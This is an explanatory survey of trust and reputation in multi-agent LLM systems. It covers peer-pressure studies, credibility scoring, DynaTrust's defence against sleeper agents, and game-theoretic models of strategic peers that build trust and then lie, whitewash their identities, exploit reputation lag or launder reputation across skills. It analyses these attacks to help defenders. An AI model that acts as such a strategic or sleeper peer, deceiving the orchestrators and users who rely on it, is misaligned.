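When no peer was right, having a profile lowered Gemini's score by 37.5 points, to 35.0%. It also scored 35.0% under Flip, so it apparently gained nothing from the correct answer that a distrusted peer offered there. DeepSeek did make some use of such answers, scoring 62.5% under Flip and 45.0% when no peer was right.

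Answering first improved all three models' scores, by up to 20 points, and left their scores on ordinary questions the same or slightly higher. It takes only one extra step of reasoning. But Gemini still got only 55.0% when it answered first, compared with 90.0% alone, so it must have abandoned many correct answers. Zhou and colleagues think that the training data would also have to include misleading peers. They reported no Flip results for answering first, so it isn't clear how well it protects against a trusted peer that starts to mislead.

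The paper's impact statement acknowledges the danger of trusting peers too much when they were reliable in the past but later fail or come under someone else's control. The newest models in these experiments date from late 2025. A stronger model may be better at noticing a trusted peer's mistake, but the table gives little reason to assume so, since Gemini had the highest solo scores of the three and the largest drops.

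### Trusting the peers that agree

A model that uses its own judgment to grade its peers may come to trust the peers that share its opinions. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of trust in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, using KAIROS, a benchmark that simulates quiz contests.

Song and colleagues first recorded the model's own answer to each of 3,000 multiple-choice questions. They then asked each question again, adding answers from three to six peers and an invented four-round history in which the peers had agreed with the model's past answers from 0% to 100% of the time. They call this percentage the trust level, but it measures only agreement, so a peer that had shared all of the model's mistakes would get 100%.

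Past agreement made the models easier to mislead. When peers pushed the most plausible wrong option, Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its originally correct answers if those peers had never agreed with it before, and 54.0% if they always had. For the least plausible wrong option, the figure fell from 73.6% to 51.2%. The implausible option was therefore easier to resist than the plausible one when the peers had never agreed with the model, but not when they always had.

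Rapport also made the model more willing to accept corrections, though the effect was much smaller. When the model had got a question wrong and its peers gave the right answer, it switched to theirs 67.1% of the time if they had never agreed with it and 72.5% if they always had. Song and colleagues found that, across the models, peers usually caused more errors than they corrected, partly because competent models start with more right answers to lose.

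Prompting a model to be confident and evaluate its peers critically didn't solve the problem. With one such prompt, Qwen2.5-3B's score on a set of maths problems rose from 32.1% to 63.4% when it worked alone, but fell from 36.6% to 34.2% when peers were present.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy in both conditions, but the best set-up still averaged 65.6% alone and 60.7% with peers. The first version of the paper concluded that this training left models less robust to social influence than before. The 2026 conference version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, instead reports that carefully configured training improves both robustness and overall performance in the more vulnerable models. The original experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to larger models.

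### Scores that a judge model keeps up to date

Instead of having an agent read a history, a system can maintain a running score for each peer and pass it to whichever model merges the answers. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start every agent at a default such as 0.5 and update its score after each question:

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

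The reward rates the team's final answer from −1 to 1. The contribution is the agent's share in producing that answer, and η sets the speed of learning. When agents don't communicate, the system can calculate contributions with Shapley values, a method from game theory that compares the result with and without each agent across all possible subteams. Otherwise, a judge model reads the conversation and estimates each agent's share. In the main experiments, the judge was GPT-4o mini, which was stronger than the agents it judged.

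If an agent with a score of 0.5 contributes 0.4 to a wrong answer that earns a reward of −1, its score falls to 0.48 when η is 0.1. An agent with the same score that contributed nothing stays at 0.5. However, Ebrahimi and colleagues' worked examples follow a slightly different rule. Their numbers fit if one first subtracts an equal share, 0.2 in a team of five, from each contribution. The first agent then falls only to 0.49, and the one that contributed nothing rises to 0.51.

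Either way, the score measures an agent's influence on the team's results, which can differ from the truth of the agent's own claims. In one worked example, the correct option was B and the team answered C. The judge assigned most of the blame to two agents, one of which had answered B at every step recorded for it. That agent lost credit, while two agents that had ended on A, also wrong, gained some.

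The scores still helped in most of the experiments, which mainly used teams of two honest agents and three instructed to introduce subtle errors. On school-level maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B teams reached 75.5% accuracy when the merging model used the scores, 10.5 points higher than when it did not. On multiple-choice maths and statistics questions, they reached 43.0%, a gain of 25.5 points. Ebrahimi and colleagues also report that their method beat the alternatives when four of five agents were adversarial, a case in which a simple vote would probably fail.

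This is encouraging, but the adversaries were fairly weak. Some of them drifted towards the correct answer during the discussion, and plain majority voting did better than credibility scores on the school-level maths problems even though most of the team was adversarial. In a test that varied the number of adversaries from one to four, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions stayed around 31% with scores and never exceeded 24% when answers were merged without them. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the team knew little to begin with.

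The method also depends heavily on the judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the much smaller Llama 3.2 cut the best team's accuracy on the school-level maths problems by 54%. In a programming test, even GPT-4o mini often rewarded faulty code. The scored team solved 12% to 16% of the programming problems, while a single agent working before any discussion solved 32%. Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that if a better judge is available, giving that judge the task directly may be more effective.

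### Peers that change their behaviour

The adversaries in the credibility experiments kept the same instructions throughout. None of them worked honestly to build up a score before turning adversarial, so the experiments don't show how well the system would handle a conditional deceiver. Ebrahimi and colleagues hide the scores from the agents to discourage gaming, and warn that real adversaries may behave less predictably than theirs.

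The update rule suggests the system would react slowly. The worked examples imply a value of about 0.1 for η. Suppose an agent has earned a score of 0.8 and then starts to mislead the team, contributing 0.4 to each wrong answer. Under the published formula, its score would fall back to 0.5 after 12 wrong answers in a row. Under the rule that fits the worked examples, this would take 24.

Some later systems are designed to respond faster. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) sets each agent's trust weight by squaring its accuracy on warm-up questions, so 80% accuracy gives a weight of 0.64. The system writes this weight next to the agent's messages in the prompts of the agents that read them. In one variant, the weights stay fixed after the warm-up, so a peer that answers accurately during it keeps its influence whatever it does later. Another variant uses ten warm-up questions and then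 updates the weights on a random 20% of later questions. If a peer started lying on every question after the warm-up, this variant would miss four lies on average before it checked one.

*DynaTrust* (2026) is a defence against conditional deceivers, also known as sleeper agents. It criticises most defences for assuming that an agent's reliability stays stable. It represents trust with a beta distribution, like the one behind the basic reliability formula, but gives good and bad evidence unequal effects. Trust grows slowly over many harmless interactions, can collapse after a single confirmed unsafe action, and then takes a long run of good work to rebuild. This limits what a sleeper agent can do after an auditor has caught it, but the agent still has all its accumulated trust the first time it acts unsafely. An honest agent could also take a long time to regain trust if the auditor wrongly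 classes one of its mistakes as an attack.

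## When does it pay to build up trust and then lie?

A *strategic peer* decides claim by claim whether to be accurate, unlike a sleeper agent, which waits for a trigger that somebody chose in advance. It may tell the truth for months because a good record brings in work, then lie when it would gain more from the lie than from keeping its record. With a language-model agent, the operator who writes its instructions may be the one making this calculation.

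Economists have modelled agents who build up trust and then lie since at least the 1980s. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers a listener who depends on an informant without knowing whether the informant is a friend, who wants the listener to decide well, or an enemy, who wants the listener to decide badly. The listener can judge the informant only by past advice, so an enemy who lied straight away would soon lose the listener's trust. The enemy does better by giving accurate and valuable information while the stakes are low, and lying once they are high enough.

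Early truths are weak evidence that a speaker is a friend if an enemy would have told them too. Suppose a friend always tells the truth, and the listener starts out thinking that friend and enemy are equally likely. If an enemy would lie half the time about a decision of this size, one true claim raises the probability of a friend to 2/3. If an enemy would certainly tell the truth about so small a matter, the probability stays at 1/2. Similarly, a clean log isn't evidence against an agent being one that deceives only under some condition, if that condition hasn't arisen yet. Fifty correct answers about the libraries in a hobby project would therefore give an orchestrator little evidence about what the peer will say when a bank asks.

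### What a lie costs the liar

Suppose that being trusted is worth v to a peer in every round, and that a lie brings it an extra gain g in the round in which it lies. The orchestrator discovers the lie at once and never relies on the peer again. The peer values income in the next round at a fraction δ of the same income now. This fraction, the *discount factor*, can represent impatience, or the chance that the relationship lasts another round. A liar gives up v in every later round, which is worth

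δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv ÷ (1 − δ)

so honesty pays only if

g ≤ δv ÷ (1 − δ)

With v = 1 and δ = 0.99, the threshold is 99, so the peer stays honest unless a single lie is worth more than 99 rounds of ordinary income. With δ = 0.9, the threshold is only 9.

Reputation does not deter some peers from lying. Later rounds are worth nothing to an agent built solely to delete a company's backups, so v is 0 and any gain is enough reason for it to lie. The threshold is also 0 for a peer that knows it is doing its last job, perhaps because its operator plans to replace it next week.

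The threshold of 99 overstates how well reputation deters lying, because it assumes that every lie is discovered immediately and that the penalty lasts forever. If the orchestrator catches a lie only with probability d, and otherwise trusts the peer as before, the expected loss from lying is d times as large. The threshold falls to 49.5 if half of all lies are caught, and to 9.9 if one in ten is. For the peer that wrongly calls a library safe, the chance of being caught is probably closer to one in ten than to one in two.

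### Lies that pass for mistakes

Even when the orchestrator learns that a claim was false, it may not know that the claim was a lie. *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to informants whose own information is unreliable. Its examples are company insiders and financial gurus, who can profit by distorting what they announce about an asset. Since an honest guru is sometimes wrong too, the public can't tell whether a bad forecast was a lie. An opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

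An opportunist can hide occasional lies among the errors that an honest peer would also make. If an honest peer is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, an opportunist with equally good information that reports the opposite of what it believes on one claim in 20 is right 90.5% of the time. An orchestrator that starts from even odds, marks every claim correctly and knows both accuracy rates would need about 176 claims, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the peer is the opportunist, and the opportunist would have told about nine lies by then.

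If the opportunist lies on only one claim in 100, it is right 94.1% of the time, and the orchestrator needs about 3,700 claims to detect it. By then it has told about 37 lies. So a peer that lies less often can tell more lies before it is detected, and it can save them for the claims where lying benefits it most.

Benabou and Laroque don't expect reputation to stop insiders from building up trust and then lying. They conclude that when truthfulness is hard to verify, markets may need to restrict trading by insiders, which removes the profit from lying.

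In the very long run, though, such a peer can't keep its good reputation. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that when feedback is noisy, a player can't indefinitely sustain a reputation for behaviour that it would have reason to abandon if everyone knew its motives. Their follow-up, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), describes the setting as one informed player facing a series of short-lived opponents. Roughly, once the opponents are almost sure that the player is honest, they attribute one more bad outcome to bad luck, so cheating has almost no downside for the player and it sometimes cheats. But a player that keeps cheating produces slightly more bad outcomes than an honest one would, and the opponents eventually notice the difference.

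The theorem implies that a strategic peer's excellent reputation is temporary. This is some reassurance to an orchestrator with unlimited time, but the theorem gives no useful limit on how long that reputation can last. When a peer's reputation is at its height, an orchestrator cannot tell from the score alone whether the decline has started.

### Coming back under a new name

*Whitewashing* means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. For a program, this may take no more than registering another name. Suppose that re-entry costs a fee of 2, payable at once, and that a newcomer earns nothing for its first ten rounds. With v = 1 and δ = 0.99, a liar who comes back loses

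2 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 11.5

where permanent exclusion would have cost it 99. A gain of 20 would not have tempted this peer before. Now the lie leaves it 8.5 better off, and it can do the same again under the next name.

The orchestrator can raise the threshold by treating newcomers worse. To deter lies that gain up to 50 with the same fee, it would have to withhold a newcomer's income for 66 rounds. But it can't tell an honest newcomer from a returning liar, so honest newcomers would also go unpaid for 66 rounds and lose nearly half the discounted value of their lifetime income.

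*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that this burden on newcomers is hard to avoid. It studies a large population whose members repeatedly meet at random and can change their names at any time. Much cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with established reputations. A liar who changes names then has to accept that treatment again.

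Friedman and Resnick prove that when players have finite lives and sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium, including any that welcomes strangers, sustains significantly more cooperation than the one with dues. The mistakes matter because without them a community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single betrayal, and never have to carry out the threat. If people occasionally slip, the community would soon have to carry it out, and cooperation would end.

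Entry fees let a community trust newcomers from the start, but they shut out honest players who expect to earn little. Another option is to give each party a free pseudonym that it can't replace. This prevents whitewashing (escaping a bad record by taking a new name) without revealing who anyone is, but somebody has to make sure that each party gets only one pseudonym.

This creates a *bootstrapping problem* for an agent network, because a peer needs a record before anyone will rely on it but can't build one until someone does. Under the log-odds weighting rule, a peer with no history has a weight of zero, which is about as severe as a penalty on newcomers can be.

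An orchestrator can soften this by asking newcomers questions and checking their answers later without acting on them. An honest newcomer can then build a record with little burden on anyone. A liar returning under a new identity can do the same, because giving correct answers that nobody acts on takes only some computing time. A trial period deters this whitewashing only to the extent that passing it takes substantial resources, so one that takes few mostly measures competence.

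### How slowly an average turns

A liar with a long record of true claims may not need a new name. If a peer makes 100 true claims and then ten false ones, the beta formula gives it 101/112, or 0.90. An honest newcomer with five true claims and no false ones gets 6/7, or 0.86. The first peer would have to make 16 false claims in a row to rank below the newcomer.

Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor, which shrinks the old counts, makes a large difference here.

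| History | Plain estimate | With a forgetting factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 true | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 100 true | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 100 true, 1 false | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 100 true, 10 false | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 100 true, 10 false, 20 true | 0.92 | 0.85 |

With forgetting, a single lie puts the veteran marginally below the newcomer. But an honest mistake has the same effect, so the orchestrator gets a score that reacts quickly and is less stable. Forgetting also discounts bad evidence, so the liar needs only 20 true claims to get back above the newcomer. If evidence fades with time instead, as it does in Cairn, the peer may only have to keep quiet. Cairn's half-life is three days, so after nine days of silence, ten bad ratings weigh little more than a single fresh one.

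A strategic peer can also lie at regular intervals. Suppose the orchestrator relies on any peer whose score is at least 0.8. Under plain averaging, a peer can lie on nearly one claim in five indefinitely. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it can lie once in every 12 claims without its score ever dropping below 0.8. That is an improvement, but the peer still chooses which claim in each dozen to lie about. These formulas count a false claim about a spelling mistake and a false claim about the backups equally, so the peer can make its eleven true claims about trivial matters and lie about an important one.

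### Lying faster than the news travels

Suppose the orchestrator discovers the peer's first lie only after 50 further rounds, rather than before the next claim as assumed so far. The peer can then lie in all 51 rounds before it loses its income. With v = 1 and δ = 0.99, the lost income is worth about 59.9, and a gain of g in each of the 51 rounds is worth about 40.1g. Honesty is therefore more profitable only if g is below about 1.5, whereas the threshold was 99 without the delay.

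Sirur and Muller's *The Reputation Lag Attack* models delays in the spread of news among users who share reports. In the model, users pass on what they know at random intervals. An attacker gets occasional chances to act, and each time it can treat one user well, treat one badly or do nothing. Every user accepts a stranger, and a user accepts the attacker as long as its score, based on the good and bad acts the user has heard of, is high enough. The attack succeeds when a user accepts the attacker but would have rejected it if all the news had already arrived.

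There is a proof that, when old acts count as much as recent ones, no order of play is better for the attacker than behaving well first, waiting for the good reports to spread, and then behaving as badly as possible until the users reject it. The proof assumes the attacker knows in advance when every message will pass between users, which is unrealistic but gives a worst case. The result no longer applies if a forgetting factor gives older acts less weight, because the good reports would lose value while the attacker waits.

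Sirur and Muller also prove that faster communication among users hurts the attacker on average, and that deciding whether an attacker can get away with a given number of bad acts is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. The difficulty of this problem does little to protect defenders, because an attacker can do well without a perfect plan.

It isn't clear how common the attack is. Sirur and Muller know of no well-documented cases, though they suspect that people have classified some as other kinds of fraud. In an earlier simulation by Kerr and Cohen, the attack was less profitable than others on the same markets. Sirur and Muller think the simulation modelled lag too narrowly, because it had a fixed delay before each buyer discovered the cheating and no delay in passing on the news. Software agents may be more exposed than human buyers and sellers, since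 one program can deal with hundreds of others before a single bad report arrives.

### When a better reputation raises the temptation

A good reputation brings a peer steady income and also leads others to entrust more to it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) builds this into a model of AI agents that sell services under blockchain identities, which are often cheap to create.

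An agent in their model has a score and a "maturity", which measures how much recent evidence supports the score. Both attract business. Call the volume of business that clients entrust to the agent W. An honest agent earns a fee, a fraction f of W. A cheating agent takes a larger fraction θ of W, once, and then either starts again as a newcomer or carries on under its damaged name. Putting these quantities into the incentive condition, and leaving aside the cost and proceeds of starting again, gives

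(θ − f)W ≤ δfW ÷ (1 − δ), which simplifies to θ ≤ f ÷ (1 − δ)

The volume cancels out because a bigger reputation raises the gain and the loss from cheating in the same proportion, so it gives no extra protection. The fixed cost of starting again remains, but it matters less as W grows. Gatta and colleagues prove a matching result for when each job changes the reputation only slightly and the agent has posted no deposit. The temptation to cheat rises with reputation if θ is greater than f ÷ (1 − δ) and falls if θ is smaller.

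In their baseline, an agent that cheats takes 70% of its volume, the fee f is 6%, and starting again costs 0.05 on a scale where the largest possible volume is 1. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, f ÷ (1 − δ) is 1.2, which is more than the whole volume, and their formula implies that no agent cheats. With a δ of 0.9, the ratio is 0.6, and an agent cheats once its volume exceeds about 0.45. An agent with a score of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.1 then has a volume of 0.3 and stays honest, while one with the same score and a maturity of 0.5 has a volume of 0.67 and cheats. A client who preferred the agent with the longer record would therefore choose the one that cheats.

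These figures are for the limiting case where honest work doesn't change reputations at all. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically, the limiting case matched it closely if each job moved the reputation by about 0.1%, but poorly if each job moved it by 10% or 20%.

They also compare what happens after the agent cheats. If it keeps its name, the bad rating is averaged in slowly. At an update rate of 1%, a score of 0.90 drops only to about 0.89, and the agent keeps its maturity. If it has to start again, its score and maturity both fall to 0.01. In their numerical solutions, the forced restart generally left fewer situations in which cheating benefited the agent. Expelling a cheat and letting it return as a stranger can therefore deter cheating more than letting it keep its name with a lower score, even though a whitewasher would choose to restart under a harsher system.

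In the model, even an agent that always stays honest does best to put in less effort as its score rises, because it has less to gain by improving the score. A peer near the top of the scale may therefore become careless without ever intending to lie.

These results are theoretical, with numerical examples. Gatta and colleagues ran no language models, and they assume an agent that knows the rules exactly and plans ahead indefinitely. A real agent might cheat less than the theory predicts, because its training discourages cheating, or more, because it miscalculates.

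### Sleeper agents under a running trust score

*DynaTrust* reports experiments on teams of language-model agents in which some of the coding agents were sleepers. The sleepers worked normally until they met a prompt meant to set off an attack, then sent harmful instructions or code to the other agents. The teams worked on programming problems, with one such prompt for every five problems. The experiments covered four multi-agent frameworks and five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

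A small model screens every message between agents and passes doubtful ones to a jury of other agents, whose votes are weighted by their own trust scores and stated confidence. The verdict then changes the sender's trust score, and the system replaces any agent whose score falls below 0.3 with a clean copy.

This defence blocked 92.4% of attacks on average, compared with 48.7% for AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each message without considering history. The teams still completed 84.9% of their ordinary tasks, almost as many as the 85.4% they completed without a defence. A stricter rule that isolated an agent after one failed check blocked slightly more attacks, 94.8%, but the teams completed only 66.5% of their ordinary tasks.

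Most of the protection came from examining the messages. Without evolving trust scores, the screening and the jury blocked about 80% of attacks, averaged over the 20 combinations of framework and model. Adding the scores raised that to about 92% and cut false alarms from about 6.6% to 2.4%. These results are consistent with an agent's history working best as a supplement to evidence about the message itself.

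In a case study of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the sleeper's trust score fell sharply when it attacked at turns 7 and 34, and partly recovered in between. The system didn't remove the agent until turn 69, when its score reached 0.226. The drops suggest that the jury noticed at least some of the attacks as they happened, so the late removal doesn't necessarily mean that the earlier attacks succeeded. But the delay seems at odds with the claim that one confirmed malicious act can make trust collapse. The tolerance that protects an honest agent after a false alarm also allowed this one to stay for more than 60 turns after its first attack.

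The defence relies on most of the jurors being honest, as the paper acknowledges. It also relies on jurors being able to recognise an attack by reading it, which they can do here because the harmful content came from AdvBench, a collection of overtly dangerous requests. If a sleeper reported "no flaw present" about a flawed library, its message would look the same as an honest report about a sound one.

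### Where reputation does deter

Reputation keeps many people honest, and there is some evidence that it can do the same for language-model agents. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested the RepuNet system on groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner and of itself, with a score from −1 to 1. It can gossip about the partner to other agents, and it decides whether to keep the partner as a contact.

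The agents faced three dilemmas. In the first, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the second, agents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme that benefited everybody but inconvenienced its members. In the third, a trustee proposed how to share the proceeds of an investment, received the money, and could then keep or break the agreement. The table gives average cooperation rates over the last five rounds of five runs.

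| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Without gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip but no reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

These effects were very large and held in every run. Ren and colleagues also found that agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and cut off the defectors. Gossip added only a few points, perhaps because the agents tended to avoid negative comments. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive, which made it little use for warning others about a cheat.

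The incentive condition suggests why reputation worked so well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gains an agent 2 extra points once. If the others respond by defecting, the agent then gets 1 point per round instead of 3, losing 2 points each time. Honesty therefore pays if δ is at least 0.5, meaning that the agent can expect at least one more round on average. The set-up also favoured honesty because the stakes never rose, every partner saw at once what the agent had done, and agents could not return under a new name. But the agents may not have weighed these incentives at all. RepuNet prompts each one to reflect on its own reputation, and a language model asked to do that may simply imitate a reputable person.

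The investment game comes closest to testing truthfulness, because the trustee makes a promise and then keeps or breaks it. A rate of 0.98 is good evidence that reputations can make such agents keep promises when the other side sees the result immediately. It doesn't show whether they would report a library's flaws accurately to someone who may not discover a falsehood for a year, or what they would do if a defector gained 500 points instead of 5 in one round out of a hundred. With δ = 0.99, the 2 points lost in each later round add up to only 198, so a strategic peer would cooperate until that round came and then defect.

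## Does a record carry over to a new task or a changed agent?

A peer's record can mislead even if every entry is genuine and the peer has never lied. The entries may concern a different kind of task, or they may come from a model that has since been replaced under the same name.

### One score for many skills

Suppose a peer got 88 of 90 code reviews right but only 4 of 10 contract translations. The beta formula gives it 0.91 for the whole record but 0.42 for translations alone. An orchestrator that needs a contract translated and looks only at the overall score will prefer this peer to a translator that is right 85% of the time.

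The obvious remedy is a separate record for each kind of task. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes this for agents that may be good at code review and poor at creative writing, and *AgentReputation* (2026) ties each score to the context in which the agent earned it. These records require someone to note what each task was, but *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, makes the skill label on each piece of feedback optional.

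Separate records for each skill are also short. An agent with 200 checked tasks spread over 20 skills has ten per skill on average, and may have none for the skill the orchestrator needs. Systems can fill the gap using evidence from related skills. For example, an agent that reliably makes payments in one app can probably split bills in another.

### Borrowing from related skills

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study when this borrowing helps and whether it is safe. They estimate an agent's ability at a skill with a weighted average over all the skills in its record:

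estimate = sum of (w × n × score) ÷ sum of (w × n)

Here n is the number of tasks the agent has done in a given skill, and the score is its average result on them, from 0 to 1. The weight w is 1 for the skill in question, 0 for unrelated skills, and β for related ones, where β is between 0 and 1 and sets how much related skills count. If β is 0, only the agent's record in the skill in question counts. If every weight is 1, the formula gives a single global score.

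Suppose an honest agent has averaged 0.90 over 10 phone tasks and 0.60 over 20 note-taking tasks. With β at 0.1, its estimate for phone tasks is (10 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.60) ÷ (10 + 0.1 × 20) = 10.2 ÷ 12 = 0.85. The 20 note-taking tasks together count as much as two phone tasks.

Xia and Wang first simulated 12 agents with four skills. They measured *regret*, the gap in true ability between the best agent for a skill and the agent the system picks. When agents were highly specialised and had done one task per skill, borrowing cut regret from 0.176 to 0.107. The advantage disappeared as direct evidence accumulated, and borrowing a fixed amount between unrelated skills made the choices slightly worse. A β of 0.1 gave nearly all the benefit, so they used that value in their later tests.

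Xia and Wang then analysed public logs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps and a program checks the results. The logs cover 14 agents on the same 168 tasks, which Xia and Wang sorted into seven skills by the main app involved. The best agent overall averaged 0.743, but different agents came first on phone, payment and music tasks. Choosing the best agent for each app raised the average to 0.784. Choosing the best agent for each individual task, which nobody could do in advance, would have raised it to 0.933.

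Xia and Wang call this gain small but genuine. It is probably smaller than it looks, because they scored both policies on the same log they had used to choose the agents. On an honest log, the per-app choice can't score below the other policy, since it takes the agent with the highest score for each app, even if that agent was just lucky. With about 24 tasks per app, a success rate has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, and the gain was 5.4 points.

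The other AppWorld results fit this suspicion. The gain was only 0.010 on a harder set with twice as many tasks per app, but 0.059 to 0.089 on three smaller sets with about half as many. Xia and Wang attribute the differences to how strongly the skills are correlated in each set, which may be partly right. Testing the agents on tasks that played no part in choosing them would help to settle the question.

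### One task is enough

*Reputation laundering* means using a record earned on one kind of task to gain trust on another. Xia and Wang added an imaginary attacker to the AppWorld pool. It had a perfect score on note-taking, no phone tasks in its record and no ability to do them. Among the honest agents, scores on the two skills correlated at 0.86, so it was statistically reasonable to use one to estimate the other. With β at 0.1, the system sent the phone tasks to the attacker and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. That figure seems to be the loss on phone tasks alone, where the best honest agent would score about 0.94 and the attacker zero.

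The attacker succeeds because all the evidence about its performance on phone tasks comes from note-taking tasks. If it has done B note-taking tasks with an average score of s, its estimated score for phone tasks is (β × B × s) ÷ (β × B), which equals s because B and β cancel.

| Note-taking tasks | β | Calculation | Estimate for phone tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 ÷ 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 0.1 | 2.4 ÷ 2.4 | 1.00 |
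| 24 | 0.05 | 1.2 ÷ 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 ÷ 10 | 1.00 |

The honest agent with ten real phone tasks had an estimate of 0.85, so it ranks below an attacker that has completed a single note-taking task. A small β reduces the weight of borrowed evidence only relative to direct evidence, and the attacker has no direct evidence.

Limiting how many note-taking tasks count towards a score fails because the attacker needs only one. Verifying the entries doesn't help either, since the attacker really did complete that task. Xia and Wang also tried capping how much a score can borrow from a related skill, but this didn't stop the attack. They then tried estimating from the data how closely the skills are related, which failed because these skills really are related. A detector identified the attacker perfectly, but this made no difference unless the system acted on the warning.

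The attack can also make separate records for each skill look worse than a single score. An operator might check whether separate records are worthwhile by comparing per-skill choices with a single global choice. On the honest phone and note-taking data, this check showed a gain of 0.19 from choosing per skill. When the global comparison included the attacker's perfect score, the check showed a loss of 0.06, which would encourage the operator to go back to one score.

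Part of the problem is that the average ignores how much evidence there is. Adding the beta formula's two imaginary outcomes would stop the cancellation. The attacker with one note-taking task would get (0.1 + 1) ÷ (0.1 + 2), or 0.52, and the honest agent (10.2 + 1) ÷ (12 + 2), or 0.80. The attacker would need more than 30 note-taking tasks to overtake the honest agent, so a cap would have some effect again. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* similarly claims that Cairn limits manipulation by pulling the scores of agents with little evidence towards the middle. Xia and Wang didn't test this remedy, and a program may be able to finish 30 easy tasks in minutes.

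### Refusing to borrow

The defence that worked in the tests stops an agent from borrowing until it has done at least one task in the skill itself. This gate cut the attacker's regret from 0.94 back to 0 and left the choices among honest agents unchanged.

This protection disadvantages honest newcomers. An agent that is excellent at note-taking and would be just as good at phone tasks gets no credit for its note-taking record until someone gives it a first phone task, even though the credit would help it most before then. Xia and Wang's data can't show how large this disadvantage is, because their honest agents had already done about 24 tasks per skill. A trial phone task would reduce it, but *AgentReputation* lists the general bootstrapping problem for newcomers as still open.

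Some risk also remains because the gate lets an agent borrow again as soon as it has any direct evidence, good or bad. Xia and Wang found that an attacker could still exploit this, but it was much harder because the attacker's failures at the target skill then counted against it. The attack was harder where the honest agents were strong. They therefore claim only to have limited the attack.

In these tests, Xia and Wang replayed published logs of agents built on older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo and inserted the attacker's record, so no attacking agent ran. The cancellation follows from the formula's algebra, so it applies to any system that pools evidence with this formula, whatever models the agents use. But the study doesn't show how many marketplaces use such a formula, or whether anyone has attacked one this way.

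### Records full of easy claims

A peer whose skills haven't changed can still get a misleading record by answering mostly easy questions. Suppose two peers each look for listed and new security flaws in libraries.

| Peer | Listed flaws | New flaws | Estimate, all claims | Estimate, new flaws only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 190 of 190 right | 5 of 10 right | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| F | 10 of 10 right | 34 of 40 right | 0.87 | 0.83 |

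E has the better overall score, but F is a much better choice for a new flaw. E may have earned its score honestly, from customers who happened to bring it easier work. A dishonest peer can produce the same pattern deliberately and quickly. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes "speed washing", in which an agent builds a record within hours from many low-stakes transactions and then exploits it once in a high-value one.

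A score that accounts for difficulty is harder to inflate with easy answers. Suppose a strong peer gets 99.5% of listed flaws and 85% of new ones right, while a weak peer gets 99% and 50%. E's 190 correct answers on listed flaws multiply the odds that it is strong by only about 2.6, because a weak peer would probably have got nearly all of them right. Its five right and five wrong answers on new flaws divide those odds by about 29. Together, the two results divide the odds by about 11.

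The orchestrator needs to know which claims were easy without relying on the peer to tell it. Xia and Wang's skill labels don't capture difficulty, so a peer could pad its record with easy tasks within a single skill and still pass their gate. The AppWorld agents couldn't do this because all 14 attempted the same tasks. An orchestrator that chooses the questions gets the same protection, but on an open platform the peer often chooses which jobs to accept.

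### The same name with a different agent behind it

An agent's record is attached to its name, but the system answering under that name can change. Hu and colleagues list the parts that can change separately: the model, the prompt, the tools, the memory, the code that coordinates them, and the context of the current job. One name may also stand for a team of agents running on different models.

Many of these changes are innocent. A provider updates a model, or an operator switches to a cheaper one, and the score stays the same. Suppose a peer with 100 correct answers out of 100 switches to a model that is right 70% of the time. On average, its beta score falls to 0.80 only after 194 further claims, about 58 of them false. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score falls below 0.80 after about six claims. Forgetting helps against changed agents, although it also lets a liar recover faster.

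The person or company controlling an agent can change too. In the later text of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, each agent identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the registered owner can let others update the file that describes the agent. A developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread objected that the identity doesn't include the underlying language model. Gatta and colleagues distinguish the *protocol identity*, a persistent registry entry, from the *economic identity* of whoever profits from the agent, and note that the standard provides only the first. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) adds that a registry entry is no evidence that a distinct operator runs the agent.

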